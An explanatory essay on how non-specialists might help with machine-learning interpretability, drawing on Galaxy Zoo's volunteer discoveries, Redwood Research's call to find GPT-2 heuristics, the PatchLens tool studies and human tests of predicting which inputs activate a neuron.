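# Citizen science in machine learning interpretability: how non-specialists can find patterns in what models take in and put out

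## What citizen science is, and what a model gives a non-specialist to look at

Interpretability is the part of machine learning research that tries to work out what a trained model does and why. A model is a program whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers adjusted during training, rather than from rules written by a programmer, so even the people who built it cannot tell how it works just by reading it. Citizen science is research in which members of the public knowingly and voluntarily collect, classify or interpret data. In citizen science applied to interpretability, people with no training in machine learning (non-specialists) would look at what goes into a model, what comes out and what happens in between, and report the patterns they see. Researchers would then test and explain those patterns.

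### Volunteers, paid workers and people who do not know they are helping

*Dark citizen science* (Riley and Mason-Wilkes, 2024) traces the term "citizen science" to two origins in 1995. In the United States, Rick Bonney of the Cornell Lab of Ornithology used it to name projects in which large numbers of non-scientists collected data on birds. In Britain, Alan Irwin gave it a more political meaning, that the public should have a say in scientific decisions. Official definitions have since blended the two. A 2020 European Commission factsheet includes everything from shaping research agendas to assessing results, and the U.S. Code (2016) describes citizen science as an open collaboration in which people take part voluntarily. A citizen science project can also be crowdsourcing, which the US government page *Crowdsourcing and citizen science* describes as an open call to a large group for help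 with a problem that many people can work on separately online.

reCAPTCHA, the test that websites use to check that a visitor is human, shows why the word "voluntarily" matters in these definitions. An early version showed two distorted words. One had a known answer and was used for the check. The other came from a scanned text that recognition software could not read, and visitors transcribed it by typing it. A later version asks people to pick out the bicycles or street signs in a photograph, and Google, which bought the system in 2009, has said that such labelled images can train machine learning systems. Riley and Mason-Wilkes point out that this is almost the same activity as sorting pictures for a science project, except that few of the people doing it know what it is for and they have little choice about it. They call this dark citizen science. They object mainly to the lack of consent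 and the unpaid labour, but there is also a practical problem, because people who do not know that a picture is data have no reason to tell anyone that it looks odd.

Crowd workers are a separate group who knowingly work for someone else, doing small tasks for a fee on platforms such as Mechanical Turk or Prolific. Machine learning researchers often hire them, and experiments with them can show what untrained people are able to see, but not whether anyone would do the task unpaid or stay afterward to ask a question.

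### Galaxy Zoo: sorting on request, and asking out of turn

Staying on to ask questions mattered a great deal in the best-known project of this kind. The Sloan Digital Sky Survey had photographed far more galaxies than astronomers could sort by eye, so in July 2007 a group of them put the pictures online and asked the public to help. Lintott, Schawinski and colleagues (2008), in *Galaxy Zoo*, describe the arrangement. A visitor read a short tutorial and then sorted 15 test galaxies, and anyone who placed more than 11 correctly was in. After that the site showed one random galaxy after another above six buttons: elliptical, clockwise spiral, anticlockwise spiral, other spiral, merger, and star or don't know. About 100,000 people made over 40 million classifications of nearly 900,000 galaxies, around 38 for each. Where professionals had sorted the same galaxies, the results were consistent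 with theirs. (Astronomers have since trained a program on volunteers' classifications.)

Volunteers did all of this sorting at the request of astronomers, who had chosen the question and the permitted answers. The volunteers had no button for flagging something that puzzled them, but they could ask about it on a forum.

On 13 August 2007 a Dutch schoolteacher, Hanny van Arkel, posted a picture of a galaxy called IC 2497 on the Galaxy Zoo forum and asked what the blue stuff below it was. William Keel, an astronomer who worked on the project, recalls in *Contributions to a Galaxy Zoo "oral history"* (2020) that about twelve volunteers had seen the image, and that only one other person posted a similar question before the object became famous. The review *Galaxy Zoo* (2011) also reports that van Arkel was the first volunteer to ask about the object, though others had seen it before her.

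Keel remembers little interest among the scientists until the end of the year, when they began to check other sky surveys and he took new images with a remote telescope. Without a spectrum (the object's light spread out by wavelength), they could not tell whether it was a nearby cloud or something enormous and extremely far away. They searched online telescope schedules for people they knew who had suitable time coming up. A spectrum taken in January 2008 showed gas at about the same distance as the neighbouring galaxy, ionised by radiation as strong as a quasar's. The galaxy's centre was much too quiet to supply that radiation. In *Galaxy Zoo*, Lintott, Schawinski and colleagues (2009) argued that the gas was a light echo, still glowing from light sent out when the galaxy's centre was a quasar, which had faded within the last 100,000 years. They did not rule out that dust was hiding a quasar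 that was still active. The object is now called "Hanny's Voorwerp" (Dutch for "object"), and van Arkel is one of the paper's authors, with the Netherlands school system as her affiliation.

The Voorwerp shows up strongly in only one of the survey's five colour bands, so the oddity was already in its measurements. A search for objects that are strong in only one band would probably have found it, but nobody had thought to run one.

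With the Green Peas, the volunteers did more of the work. The same month, van Arkel posted a small, round, green object as a joke, under the title "Give peas a chance", and others added their own finds. After four months the thread had about 300 pictures but no explanation. Then Kevin Schawinski, one of the project's astronomers, wrote that the colour came from light emitted by doubly ionised oxygen. This gave the volunteers something to check, and they began to search seriously. One went back through the posted objects and kept those with the oxygen line in their spectra. Another wrote down six criteria, including that the oxygen peak had to be taller than all the others. A third worked out how to query the survey's database. They got stuck because some objects looked like peas but had the wrong spectrum, and nobody on the thread had the training to say which objects belonged in the class.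 In July 2008 Carolin Cardamone, then a graduate student on the science team, took over the question.

Cardamone, Schawinski and colleagues (2009), in *Galaxy Zoo Green Peas*, compared about 100 of the volunteers' objects with 10,000 ordinary galaxies and 9,500 quasars at the same distances. They used the comparison to write five inequalities between an object's brightness in different colour bands, which kept the Peas and excluded nearly everything else. When they applied these inequalities to all the survey's spectra, they found 251 objects. Of the 112 with spectra good enough to classify, 80 were small galaxies forming stars rapidly, 19 had an active black hole at the centre, and 13 were a mixture.

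So the volunteers had found a real class of galaxies, along with some objects that didn't belong to it. The galaxies looked green partly because the survey's pictures show light from the red filter as green. The oxygen line falls within that filter only for galaxies in a certain range of distances. "Small green dots" described the pictures accurately, but learning about the galaxies themselves required spectra.

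### What there is to look at in a model

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each of them a word or a piece of a word. "Unhelpful" might become "un", "help" and "ful". The model's basic operation is next-token prediction. Given "The capital of France is", it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and "Paris" gets one of the highest. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating these steps to produce text as long as an essay.

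The simplest thing to show a non-specialist is an input together with its output. Anyone who uses a chatbot already has both. A user can add "I am a nurse" to a medical question, leave the rest unchanged, and see what changes in the answer.

Some patterns only appear in a large collection of outputs. A single bedtime story with a heroine named Elara reveals no pattern, but if a model uses that name in 300 stories out of 1,000, a reader can spot the repetition without any mathematics. The Human Inside Project, a language-science study, works with this sort of material. Its unpaid volunteers edit a machine-written text until they think it reads more like a person's writing, and the only skills they need are reading and writing. Their edits mark the places where something sounded wrong to them, whether or not they could say what.

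The activations inside a model are the many intermediate numbers it computes while processing an input. A neuron is a unit that produces one of them. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) gives a simple example. A neuron receives the activations 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 from the layer before it and multiplies them by weights fixed by training, here 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01. The products add up to 0.666, which is the neuron's activation. Another neuron in the same layer has the weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92. Its sum is about −3.0, and because this network replaces negative sums with zero, its activation is zero.

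A person can learn more from a list of the inputs that strongly activate a neuron than from a single activation value such as 0.666. Feucht and Bau write that asking which input makes a neuron fire most strongly is one of the most common ways to study it. They describe an experiment on a network trained to recognise scenes in photographs. The researchers marked the regions of each picture where a unit's activation was in its top 1 percent, and for one unit those regions were snow. When they held that unit at zero, the network's accuracy on ski resorts dropped by 9 to 10 percent. A program identified the regions as snow by comparing them with the output of a second network that labels objects, but anyone who has seen snow could have done this by eye. For a language model, the list consists of snippets of text with the relevant tokens highlighted.

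The items in some lists have no single thing in common. Feucht and Bau summarise work on language models by Wes Gurnee and coauthors, who found single neurons that track a recognisable property, such as whether the text is Python code. They also found polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. The list for such a neuron might include cricket scores, closing brackets and jam recipes.

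One property can also be spread over many neurons. Researchers use the word "feature" for a pattern of activations across many neurons that stands for one property of the input. Suppose neurons 12 and 40 are both high, and neuron 77 is at zero, whenever the text is French, though each of the three does other things at other times. You would have to look at the three neurons together to find the French, because no single neuron's list would reveal it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to split activations into such features. It learns to rebuild the model's activations from a large stock of features, with only a few active at once. For the token "croissant", it might return features 2051 and 8790 and almost nothing else. The features come without names, so a person or a program has to read the snippets that activate feature 2051 and notice that they are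 all about baking.

A label can fit every example a person sees and still be too broad. Gurnee and coauthors suggest that where a small model has one feature for capital letters, a larger model may have separate features for acronyms, Python constants and people shouting on the internet. Someone who saw ten snippets of shouting and wrote "capital letters" would miss that the feature responds only to shouting.

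### Who does what

Under the proposed division of labour, the non-specialist notices a pattern and describes it in ordinary words. The researcher then turns the description into something measurable, tests it on new inputs and looks for the cause. The work on the Green Pea galaxies was divided in a similar way.

Suppose a reader reports that a feature responds to apologies. The researcher gathers new apologies, along with complaints and thank-you notes, and compares the activations. If the description fits the new examples, the researcher can then test whether the feature affects what the model writes. One way is to set the feature to zero, as with the snow unit. Another is activation patching, which means copying an activation from one run of the model into another. For example, the researcher runs the model on "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Japan is", copies a single activation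 from the first run into the second, and checks whether the answer shifts from Tokyo towards Paris. If it does, that activation carried some information about the country.

Interpretability has an advantage over astronomy here, because astronomers can't switch off a quasar to see what happens to the gas next to it. But Schawinski could explain the green because physicists already knew which elements emit which spectral lines, and interpretability researchers have no comparably settled theory of the insides of language models. A researcher may receive an excellent description of a feature and still not know why the model has it.

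Involving the public makes sense partly because the work takes only ordinary skills and partly because there is so much material. An SAE can have a million features. At one minute each, reading them all once would take one person more than eight years of full-time work, for just one SAE on one model. A game called Neuronpedia later showed players lists of this kind. Science News' *An astrophysicist honors citizen scientists in the age of big data* reports a further argument from Chris Lintott, who led Galaxy Zoo. He says amateurs are in the best position to notice something unusual, because experts concentrate on the task at hand and a program may not be trained to spot it. The Voorwerp partly supports him, but most of the dozen or so volunteers who saw it clicked a button and moved on. The advantage therefore seems to lie in having many amateurs and somewhere for the rare curious one to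 ask.

But people also see patterns where there are none. A reader given ten random snippets might think of a hundred independent properties that a text can have (formal, slightly sad, mentions a person), each true of 70 percent of all text. The chance that a given property fits all ten snippets is 0.7 to the tenth power, just under 3 percent. The chance that at least one of the hundred fits all ten is about 94 percent, so the reader will nearly always find a pattern even though the snippets were chosen at random.

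More readers would help if their mistakes were independent, but sometimes they share a bias. Land, Slosar and colleagues (2008), in *Galaxy Zoo*, counted 18,471 anticlockwise and 17,100 clockwise spirals among those on whose direction at least 80 percent of votes agreed. In a universe with no preferred direction the two counts should be about equal, and chance would almost never produce a gap that wide. So the team put mirror images on the site. A real excess would have become clockwise in the mirror images, but the volunteers still saw more anticlockwise spirals. When the team took a sample and kept only the galaxies that reached 80 percent agreement both before and after mirroring, they had 739 of each. Collecting about 39 votes per galaxy had not removed the error. Land and colleagues could not tell whether it came from human vision or from the design of the website; *On the nature and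 correction of the spurious S-wise spiral galaxy winding* (2016) later concluded that it almost certainly came from the people and not the galaxies.

The team had no reliable way to tell every participant that the check used mirrored pictures. Some who discovered them concluded that the scientists were feeding them doctored data, and Keel remembers the reaction as a near-revolt.

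## Trying prompts to find a rule that the model follows

A person can run a small experiment on a language model without seeing inside it by typing some text, reading what the model adds, then changing a word and trying again. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argued in *The case for becoming a black-box investigator of language models* (2022) that more people should study models seriously in this way. ("Black-box" means that the investigator sees only inputs and outputs.) People sometimes compare interpretability to neuroscience, and Shlegeris pointed out that psychologists also learn about the brain by watching behaviour.

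His investigator would write a lot of text with a model's help, get to know its quirks, and then run specific tests, often on models of several sizes. One test would check whether the model correctly completes "Grass is green, egg yolk is", since a model that only repeats the last colour would write "green". The investigator would also alter a passage a little at a time and watch how the predictions change, to find out whether the model was making sense of the passage or relying on a shortcut, and would look for natural-seeming text that makes the model do something very strange.

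Shlegeris thought this would suit analytically strong people who love thinking about language but don't love mathematics or computer science, and he offered to consider funding some of them for a few months. When a commenter asked whether they should know some machine learning, or whether it might be better if they didn't, he replied that knowing a bit was "probably somewhat helpful for this but not very important". This was an untested guess from someone who wanted the help. Another commenter, who had tutored English as a foreign language, gave an example of what an outsider might bring. The tutor thought the mistakes in an earlier Redwood project resembled those of intermediate learners, who also lose track of what a pronoun refers to over a long text.

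Shlegeris mostly wanted ideas for his own research. He wrote that it is much easier to investigate a model when you already have good candidate behaviours to explain.

### What Redwood asked for

The same year, in *Help out Redwood Research’s interpretability team by finding heuristics implemented by GPT-2*, Redwood asked readers of an online forum to find heuristics that GPT-2 small follows. A heuristic here is a simple rule that describes what a model outputs on some class of inputs. GPT-2 small is the smallest version of a model that OpenAI released in 2019. It has 117 million adjustable numbers, which is tiny by current standards. It only continues text, so if you type a question, it may well add more questions instead of answering.

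Redwood already had a few examples. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a flower to", GPT-2 small continues with "John", and the rule is to fill in the name that has appeared only once. *Interpretability in the Wild*, which Redwood's researchers were then preparing, explains which parts of the model produce this behavior. Given "In a statement released by the Big Government Agency (", the model continues with "BGA".

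An ideal submission met three conditions. First, the situation should be common in the text on which OpenAI had trained the model. Redwood was less interested in rules for strange inputs that never occur there. Ideally, a contributor could describe the situation with a regular expression, a search pattern that a computer can run over a large body of text, such as "several capitalised words and then an opening bracket". Second, the rule should be simple, preferably enough to write as a short program that works out the expected answer. The acronym rule meets both of these conditions. The rule about John and Mary is harder to search for, because no simple pattern picks out every sentence of that kind.

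The third condition was that GPT-2 small follows the rule. Redwood required only that the model assign the expected answer a high enough probability for its output to correlate with the rule. The model did not have to give that answer every time, or even rank it first. Contributors who weren't sure could post anyway and say how confident they were.

Redwood's request also listed behaviours that people had already found. GPT-2 small puts citation numbers in order, so that [2] follows [1]. After "The keys to the cabinet" it gives "are" a higher probability than "is", although "cabinet" is the nearer noun. Redwood said it was less excited about closing brackets and close variations on known examples.

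To make the search easier, Redwood built a web app in which anyone could type a prompt into GPT-2 small, study its predictions, and copy a link that reopened the app in the same state. Contributors could post these links as evidence that others could rerun. Redwood also linked to a site that shows random snippets of text similar to the training data, and to a game in which people guess the next token of a passage. One contributor later wrote that the app and the game were both very useful.

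### What came in

The most careful submissions included a case in which the behaviour should disappear. One contributor looked at quotations interrupted to name the speaker. After "When the truth is replaced by silence," followed by "the Soviet dissenter said," GPT-2 small gave a new opening quotation mark a probability of about 71 percent. Without "When", the quotation is already a complete sentence, and the probability fell to about 12 percent. The two prompts differ only by that word and a capital letter, so topic or style is unlikely to explain the drop.

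Another contributor noticed that the model gave "or" a probability of about 40 to 60 percent after a clause that began with "Either" and ended with a comma. The same person pointed out an exception. When "Either" followed a question about whether to visit Portugal or Italy, the model predicted "way", as in "Either way is fine".

Some rules turned out to be weaker than they first looked. One contributor proposed that GPT-2 small converts units, so that "Fresno is 204 miles (" leads to "329 km)". The model mostly got the format right and the number wrong. Haoxing Du, who replied to contributors for Redwood, still found this interesting because the model seemed to favour numbers with three digits. It might be writing a number of about the right length and then "km", rather than converting miles to kilometres.

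A contributor gave the model sums in the odd form "3 + 3 = 0 +" and got correct answers, even after replacing the zero with the word "pig". But when the contributor replaced the zero with "df", the model answered 5 instead of 6. The previous line had ended in 4, and the contributor suspected that the model was just counting up.

Du's favourite was a rule about ranges. After "from 1874 to" GPT-2 small wrote 1882, after "from 5:40 am to" it wrote 8:00 am, and after "from 30 degrees to" it wrote 100 degrees. The second value was the same kind of quantity as the first, and for dates and times it was usually later. Du commented that the model seemed to have learned the rough order of numbers in various formats, though it had done badly when Du tried to get it to add.

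At least two of the submitted behaviours closely resemble ones that researchers later studied in detail. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, tested sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". Gould, Ho and colleagues, in *Mechanistically interpreting time in GPT-2 small*, used the prompt "If today is Monday, tomorrow is", which a contributor had also posted. This suggests that the contributors were choosing sensible behaviours to look at, though the researchers may have come up with the ideas independently, since several people could easily think of days of the week.

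It is unclear whether the participants were non-specialists. They read a forum with a lot of AI research on it, and they were answering a request that mentioned Python functions. Their work needed little beyond good English and patience, but that doesn't show that the general public would do it well.

### From a hunch to something that can be counted

The acronym rule illustrates the steps well. The prompts and success count in this example are invented, not results from GPT-2.

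Suppose someone types a few sentences and guesses that the model completes an acronym from the initials of the capitalised words before it. They could test this guess in different ways with five more prompts.

| End of the prompt | Answer under the rule | Reason for trying it |
|---|---|---|
| the Federal Bureau of Investigation ( | FBI | An ordinary case, but a model that had memorised "FBI" would give the same answer |
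| the Purple Kettle Society ( | PKS | An invented name, so there is nothing to remember |
| the Purple Lantern Society ( | PLS | Changing one word should change one letter |
| the International Organization for Standardization ( | IOS | The real abbreviation is ISO |
| a biography of Anna Maria Keller ( | AMK | After a person's name, writers often put a year of birth |

The second and third prompts fit the rule if the model writes PKS and PLS. The last prompt should break it, because a year is the sensible continuation after Anna Maria Keller. If the model writes a year there, the rule needs to be about organisations, not capitalised words in general. If the model writes ISO for the fourth prompt, it is probably repeating a memorised abbreviation. That would not refute the rule for unfamiliar names, but it would make famous names useless for testing it.

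The hunch also has a problem that is visible without running a prompt. In "Yesterday Tom joined the Purple Kettle Society (", the capitalised words include "Yesterday" and "Tom", so the literal answer is YTPKS, which nobody intended. A better version is that when a prompt ends with "the", three capitalised words that name an invented organisation, and an opening bracket, the model's most probable continuation is the three initials in order.

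Now the tester can write 200 names, preferably all before running any, to avoid dropping names that don't fit the rule. If the model gives the right three letters for 170 of them, the rule holds in 85 percent of cases. Three letters picked at random would be right about once in 17,576 tries, so luck can't explain the result.

Counting only exact answers is stricter than Redwood required. Suppose the model gives the letter P a probability of 0.2 percent after most names and 30 percent after names that begin with P, but ranks some other letter first. An exact count would record a failure each time, although the name clearly affects the prediction. Under Redwood's looser standard, the increase would count in the rule's favour.

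*How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?* (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, 2024) tested GPT-2 on 800 prompts made from combinations of nouns that nobody would have written before, such as "The Wreck Vibe Zipper (". The researchers supplied the correct earlier letters and tested only the next one. For example, given "The Cane Knee Lender (CK", the model had to produce L.

They scored each letter by taking the model's score for the correct capital and subtracting its highest score for a wrong one. The gap averaged 2.22. The model's scores are on a logarithmic scale, so a gap of that size makes the correct letter about nine times as probable as the most likely wrong one. Because 2.22 is an average, the model could still have gotten some letters wrong.

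García-Carrasco and colleagues also chose names according to how GPT-2 splits words into tokens, which a newcomer would be unlikely to think of. GPT-2 reads many common words as one token, while a rarer word such as "Cane" may become "C" and "ane". The researchers kept only nouns that split after the capital, 381 of 6,775, and dropped acronyms that the model would read as fewer than three tokens. This made the scoring clean, but it means that in every test word the capital was already a separate token that the model could copy. The 800 prompts are therefore weaker evidence about names made of common words, such as "Big Government Agency" in Redwood's own example.

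The work on year ranges shows another way a count can mislead. Hanna and colleagues generated 10,000 sentences from a template with 120 possible nouns, such as war, dynasty and pilgrimage. The model had to supply the last two digits of the year the event ended. They added up the probability it gave to years after the start date and subtracted the probability it gave to all other years. The result was 81.7 percent, where 100 would be perfect.

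A model that always answered 99 would also score 100 percent, without reading the start date. A second measure therefore subtracts the probability of the year just before the start date from that of the year just after it. The result was 6 percent, which is low because the model spreads its probability over many possible years, but the positive figure means that its predictions do change at the start date. The probabilities also drop off 15 to 20 years later, perhaps because the wars and dynasties in the training text usually lasted about that long. The rule "it picks a later year" is right but leaves out this drop-off.

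### When the model is the better predictor

People looking for rules often have to judge whether an output is what they would expect, but people are poor at predicting the next token. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) measured this in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, using the guessing game that Redwood recommended to contributors. Players worked through a random passage from the web, guessing each token and seeing the right answer before guessing the next. Sixty people, who were Redwood staff and advisers or members of a Facebook group, made 18,530 guesses and earned $30 an hour.

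The players were right 29 percent of the time. GPT-3, a large model for its day, was right 56 percent of the time on the same text, and even a model about the size of GPT-2 small did better than all of them. Practice didn't help much. Seven people made over 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and scored between 26 and 32 percent.

Part of the gap may come from the tokens themselves, since people don't naturally think in fragments such as "ane". When Shlegeris and colleagues kept only whole-word tokens, the gap shrank considerably, although they couldn't tell whether the awkward tokens had been the reason. In a second game, which tested more than the single best guess, 54 people saw two candidate tokens, one from the original text and one generated by GPT-2 small, and estimated how likely each was to be the real one. People again did worse than small models, but this result is weaker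 because some players found the scoring hard to understand and many people are bad at putting numbers on their confidence.

GPT-2 can beat people at this even though people write much better, because a writer needs only one good way to continue a sentence. A predictor has to assign probabilities to everything the author might have written, including rare names and the conventions of particular websites.

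The gap has grown since. Readers spend longer on words that surprise them, and *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2026) reviews studies of these reading times. Up to about 2022, models that predicted text better also matched reading times better. After that the relationship reversed, because words are much more predictable to newer models than to readers.

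Oh and Linzen attribute this to the models' memory. A child has encountered at most about 100 million words by age 12, while Meta trained Llama 3 on up to 15 trillion. A model is therefore more likely than a person to have stored the fact that Elvis Presley was born in Tupelo. It can also retrieve an exact phrase from thousands of words earlier, which most readers would have forgotten.

Someone testing prompts should therefore be slow to call a surprising output a mistake. A reader who expects "Memphis" after "Elvis Presley was born in the city of" might report the correct answer, "Tupelo", as an error. Conventions of text are harder to check than facts, which are easy to look up, because the model may have picked up on a pattern the reader has never noticed. It helps to check what usually comes next in real text. This is possible because Redwood prefers situations that are common in the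 training data, so there will be plenty of examples.

People can still find rules such as the acronym rule without out-predicting GPT-2 on a random web page. They only have to notice one kind of situation in which the answer is simple. The bigger worry is that some of what models use may not match any idea a person would think to test. Shlegeris and colleagues mention an argument, associated with the interpretability researcher Chris Olah, that models may become easier to understand as they approach human ability and harder again once they pass it. That argument would apply even to small models if they already predict text better than people do.

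### Looking inside with PatchLens

Prompts alone don't show what happens between a model's input and its output. The most direct recent attempt to let non-specialists examine this is a website that Lincroft, Chan and colleagues built and tested in *PatchLens* (2026). It runs in a browser, requires no programming, and lets users apply two techniques to models far larger than GPT-2.

The first is the logit lens. A language model processes text in a series of layers (12 in GPT-2 small), each of which adjusts the activations. After the last layer, the model converts the activations into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies this conversion to the activations after each layer, which shows what the model would have predicted if it had stopped there.

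A blogger who writes as nostalgebraist introduced the technique in *interpreting GPT* (2020). One of the test passages contained "GPT-3, an aut", where the next token was the rest of "autoregressive". Partway through the model, the top guess was the rest of "autoreceptor", and the later layers corrected it. The guesses are often nonsense in the early layers, then become words that at least fit the grammar, and then get more accurate.

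PatchLens shows these guesses in a grid, with a row for each input token and a column for each layer. For a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, "France" ranks first and "Paris" third in the cell for "Tower" at layer 20. You can read this without any mathematics, but it is easy to overinterpret.

The nostalgebraist post warns that the lens shows only some of what is going on. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the lens fails to give plausible predictions for some models, and proposes a version that researchers must fit to each model. When Gould and colleagues used the prompt "If today is Monday, tomorrow is", the activations at the word "Monday" were enough for later parts of the model to work out the answer, but the lens did not show "Monday" among its top ten tokens there. So if a word is missing from the grid, that doesn't mean the model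 has lost the information.

The second technique is activation patching, which the previous section described with the capitals of France and Japan. In PatchLens, a user enters "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", then the same prompt with the Colosseum in place of the Eiffel Tower. The model answers "Paris" to the first and "Rome" to the second. The user then drags the layer-20 cell for "Tower" onto the last piece of "Colosseum" in the same layer, and the model runs the second prompt again with that activation swapped in. The answer changes to "Paris".

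Unlike the lens, this shows that the activation was enough to change the answer. But the result covers only one place in one pair of prompts. The model may hold the same information elsewhere, and a different pair of landmarks might depend on a different layer.

Before building PatchLens, Lincroft and colleagues held a workshop for 13 philosophy graduate students with no background in machine learning research. The students used the logit lens in a programming notebook, first following a tutorial, then exploring a question of their own. Ten completed the exercise, and nine of those found signs of potentially interesting behaviour.

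One student was looking for gender stereotypes and typed "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:". Several middle layers ranked "steward" highly, but the model's final prediction was "co", presumably the start of "copilot". The high ranking of "steward" might reflect a stereotype about women on aeroplanes, but it might also just reflect that stewards and pilots turn up in the same sentences, and "steward" is the male form anyway. To find out, someone would have to try other jobs, reverse the order of the pairs, and count how often a stereotyped answer appeared. The student didn't do this, and was "not sure how I could use this to draw firm conclusions" about the model in general.

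That was typical of the group. They could easily ask questions and write single prompts, but they struggled to design an experiment with many prompts. One student generated so many variants that there was no time to look at all the graphs. These difficulties fit the proposed division of labour quite well, since volunteers would notice oddities like "steward" and researchers would run the variations. But the group was small, and graduate students in philosophy have more practice than most people at analysing arguments.

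Lincroft and colleagues later ran a controlled study with 61 crowd workers who had no formal background in AI and at least a moderate interest in how these tools work. They randomly assigned 32 to PatchLens and 29 to Transformer Explainer, a popular website that shows the parts of GPT-2 and how text passes through them. The session lasted about an hour and paid $12. The study measured what people learned and did, but not whether anyone discovered anything about a model, so we can't tell from it whether non-specialists find patterns worth a researcher's time.

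The two groups differed most clearly in whether they wrote their own prompts. Of the 32 people using PatchLens, 21 wrote at least one from scratch, compared with 1 of the 29 using Transformer Explainer. The design of the tools may explain part of this large gap. The PatchLens tutorial repeatedly suggested that people try a prompt of their own, and PatchLens shows nothing until the user runs a prompt. Transformer Explainer opens with a sentence already in place, and nine of its users never ran anything else.

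The PatchLens users mostly took the form of their questions from the tutorial. In one example, the user claims to have mentioned a favourite colour earlier and asks the model to name it, which shows that the model has only the prompt to go on. A participant turned this into "What is my mother's name again? I told you yesterday". Fourteen others made their own arithmetic patterns after seeing one. Someone running a public search for rules could use this tendency, for instance by teaching contributors to change one word and compare the results, but contributors might then all ask the same few kinds of question.

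On a test of 13 multiple-choice questions about how language models work, PatchLens users averaged 7.44 correct answers and Transformer Explainer users averaged 8.66. The difference is inconclusive because the 95 percent confidence interval includes zero, running from 2.78 questions in favour of Transformer Explainer to 0.34 in favour of PatchLens. A quarter of the gap came from one question that used the word "weights", which the PatchLens tutorial did not cover.

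The two groups rated their own understanding about equally, at 3.45 out of 5 for PatchLens and 3.30 for Transformer Explainer. But PatchLens users rated themselves above their test results on six of nine topics, while Transformer Explainer users did so on only one. Lincroft and colleagues didn't test these differences topic by topic, so this is only a hint that seeing inside a model can make people feel they understand more than they do.

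PatchLens users also had trouble with the controls. One, who had spent a lot of time dragging cells from one prompt to the other, wrote, "I don't think I got it to work". The patch may have failed, or it may have run correctly and left the answer unchanged. A researcher would learn from the second result that this activation wasn't enough to change the answer, but a beginner couldn't distinguish it from a broken website.

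## Predicting and naming what a neuron or feature responds to

The PatchLens user who wasn't sure whether a patch had worked had no right answer to check against. Researchers can avoid this problem by giving people a narrower task. They show a person inputs that strongly activate one neuron or feature, then ask which of two new inputs also activates it, which item in a set doesn't belong, or what the examples have in common.

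### Three tasks and how to score them

In a prediction task, a person studies some examples and then says which new input will strongly activate a unit. Suppose a neuron in a language model responds to rivers. Someone reads nine snippets that strongly activate it, then sees two new ones, one about a barge on the Danube and one about a tax return, and picks the barge. A program can check the answer immediately by comparing the neuron's activations on the two new snippets, so no expert has to judge it. The task measures whether the person learned something from the examples that applies to new inputs, even if they can't say what it was.

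The odd-one-out task comes from research on topic models, programs that sort the words in a collection of documents into groups that tend to appear together. In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) used a word-intrusion test to check whether these groups made sense to people. They took the five most probable words in a group, added an intruder that was improbable in that group, and asked crowd workers to find it. In "flour, oven, dough, senator, yeast, butter", nearly everyone will choose "senator". If the group is a jumble, people can only guess, and will be right about one time in six. The intruder also had to be common in another group, because people might otherwise have spotted it just because it was rare. Chang and colleagues found that models that were better at predicting unseen text sometimes had groups that made less sense to people.

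The same test works for a neuron or feature if the researcher mixes five snippets that strongly activate it with one that doesn't. The researcher knows which snippet is the intruder, so again nobody has to judge the answer. This task measures whether people can see what the examples have in common, so its result can differ from that of the prediction task. If a neuron responds to both rivers and closing brackets, a set with three river snippets, two bracket snippets and an intruder has no obvious odd one out. But someone who has seen the same five examples may still correctly choose the barge over the tax return in the prediction task.

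Writing a description measures whether a person can put the pattern into words, and here the researcher has no answer to compare with. Two people might read the same nine snippets and write "rivers" and "transport by water", and both descriptions might fit all nine. To find out which is better, someone has to use each description to predict activations on new text. (A language model can do this step, as it did in a later game for volunteers.)

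### Choosing between two photographs

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) used the prediction task to test feature visualization, a tool researchers already relied on. A CNN, or convolutional neural network, applies the same small detectors at every position in a picture. They studied Inception V1, a CNN that classifies photographs. Each unit in the experiment was one detector, with its activation averaged over the whole picture.

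Feature visualization starts with an image, usually random noise, and repeatedly changes the pixels to increase a unit's activation. Supporters of the method thought these synthetic images would show what a unit responds to more precisely than photographs, since a photograph of a dog can also contain grass, a collar and shoes. Borowski and colleagues compared the synthetic images with ordinary photographs, which served as a simple baseline.

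On each trial, one side of the screen showed nine images that strongly activated a unit, and the other side showed nine that activated it least. Between them were two new photographs. The participant clicked the one they thought would also strongly activate the unit and rated their confidence from 1 to 3. There was no time limit, and after each answer the screen marked the correct photograph.

Ten people took part in the first experiment, which covered 45 units. They were right 82 percent of the time with synthetic examples and 92 percent of the time with photographs, and they gave their correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. Without any examples, they were close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

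Lucky guesses inflate these percentages. If a person knows the answer on some trials and guesses between two options at random on the rest, 82 percent correct means they knew the answer on 64 percent of trials, and 92 percent correct means they knew it on 84 percent. People's answers don't divide so neatly into knowledge and guesses, but the correction is useful for comparing results.

All ten participants in that experiment already knew about networks of this kind, so it did not test how well lay people do. Borowski and colleagues compared 13 lay participants with 10 experts in a second experiment, which used 80 units. For the lay participants, the experimenter described strongly activating pictures as the "favorite images" of a "computer program". When participants saw nine examples on each side, they scored 91 percent with photographs and 72 percent with synthetic images. With only one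 strongly activating example, the scores dropped to 73 percent and about 64 percent. Experts and lay participants did not differ significantly (p = .44), which Borowski and colleagues had not expected.

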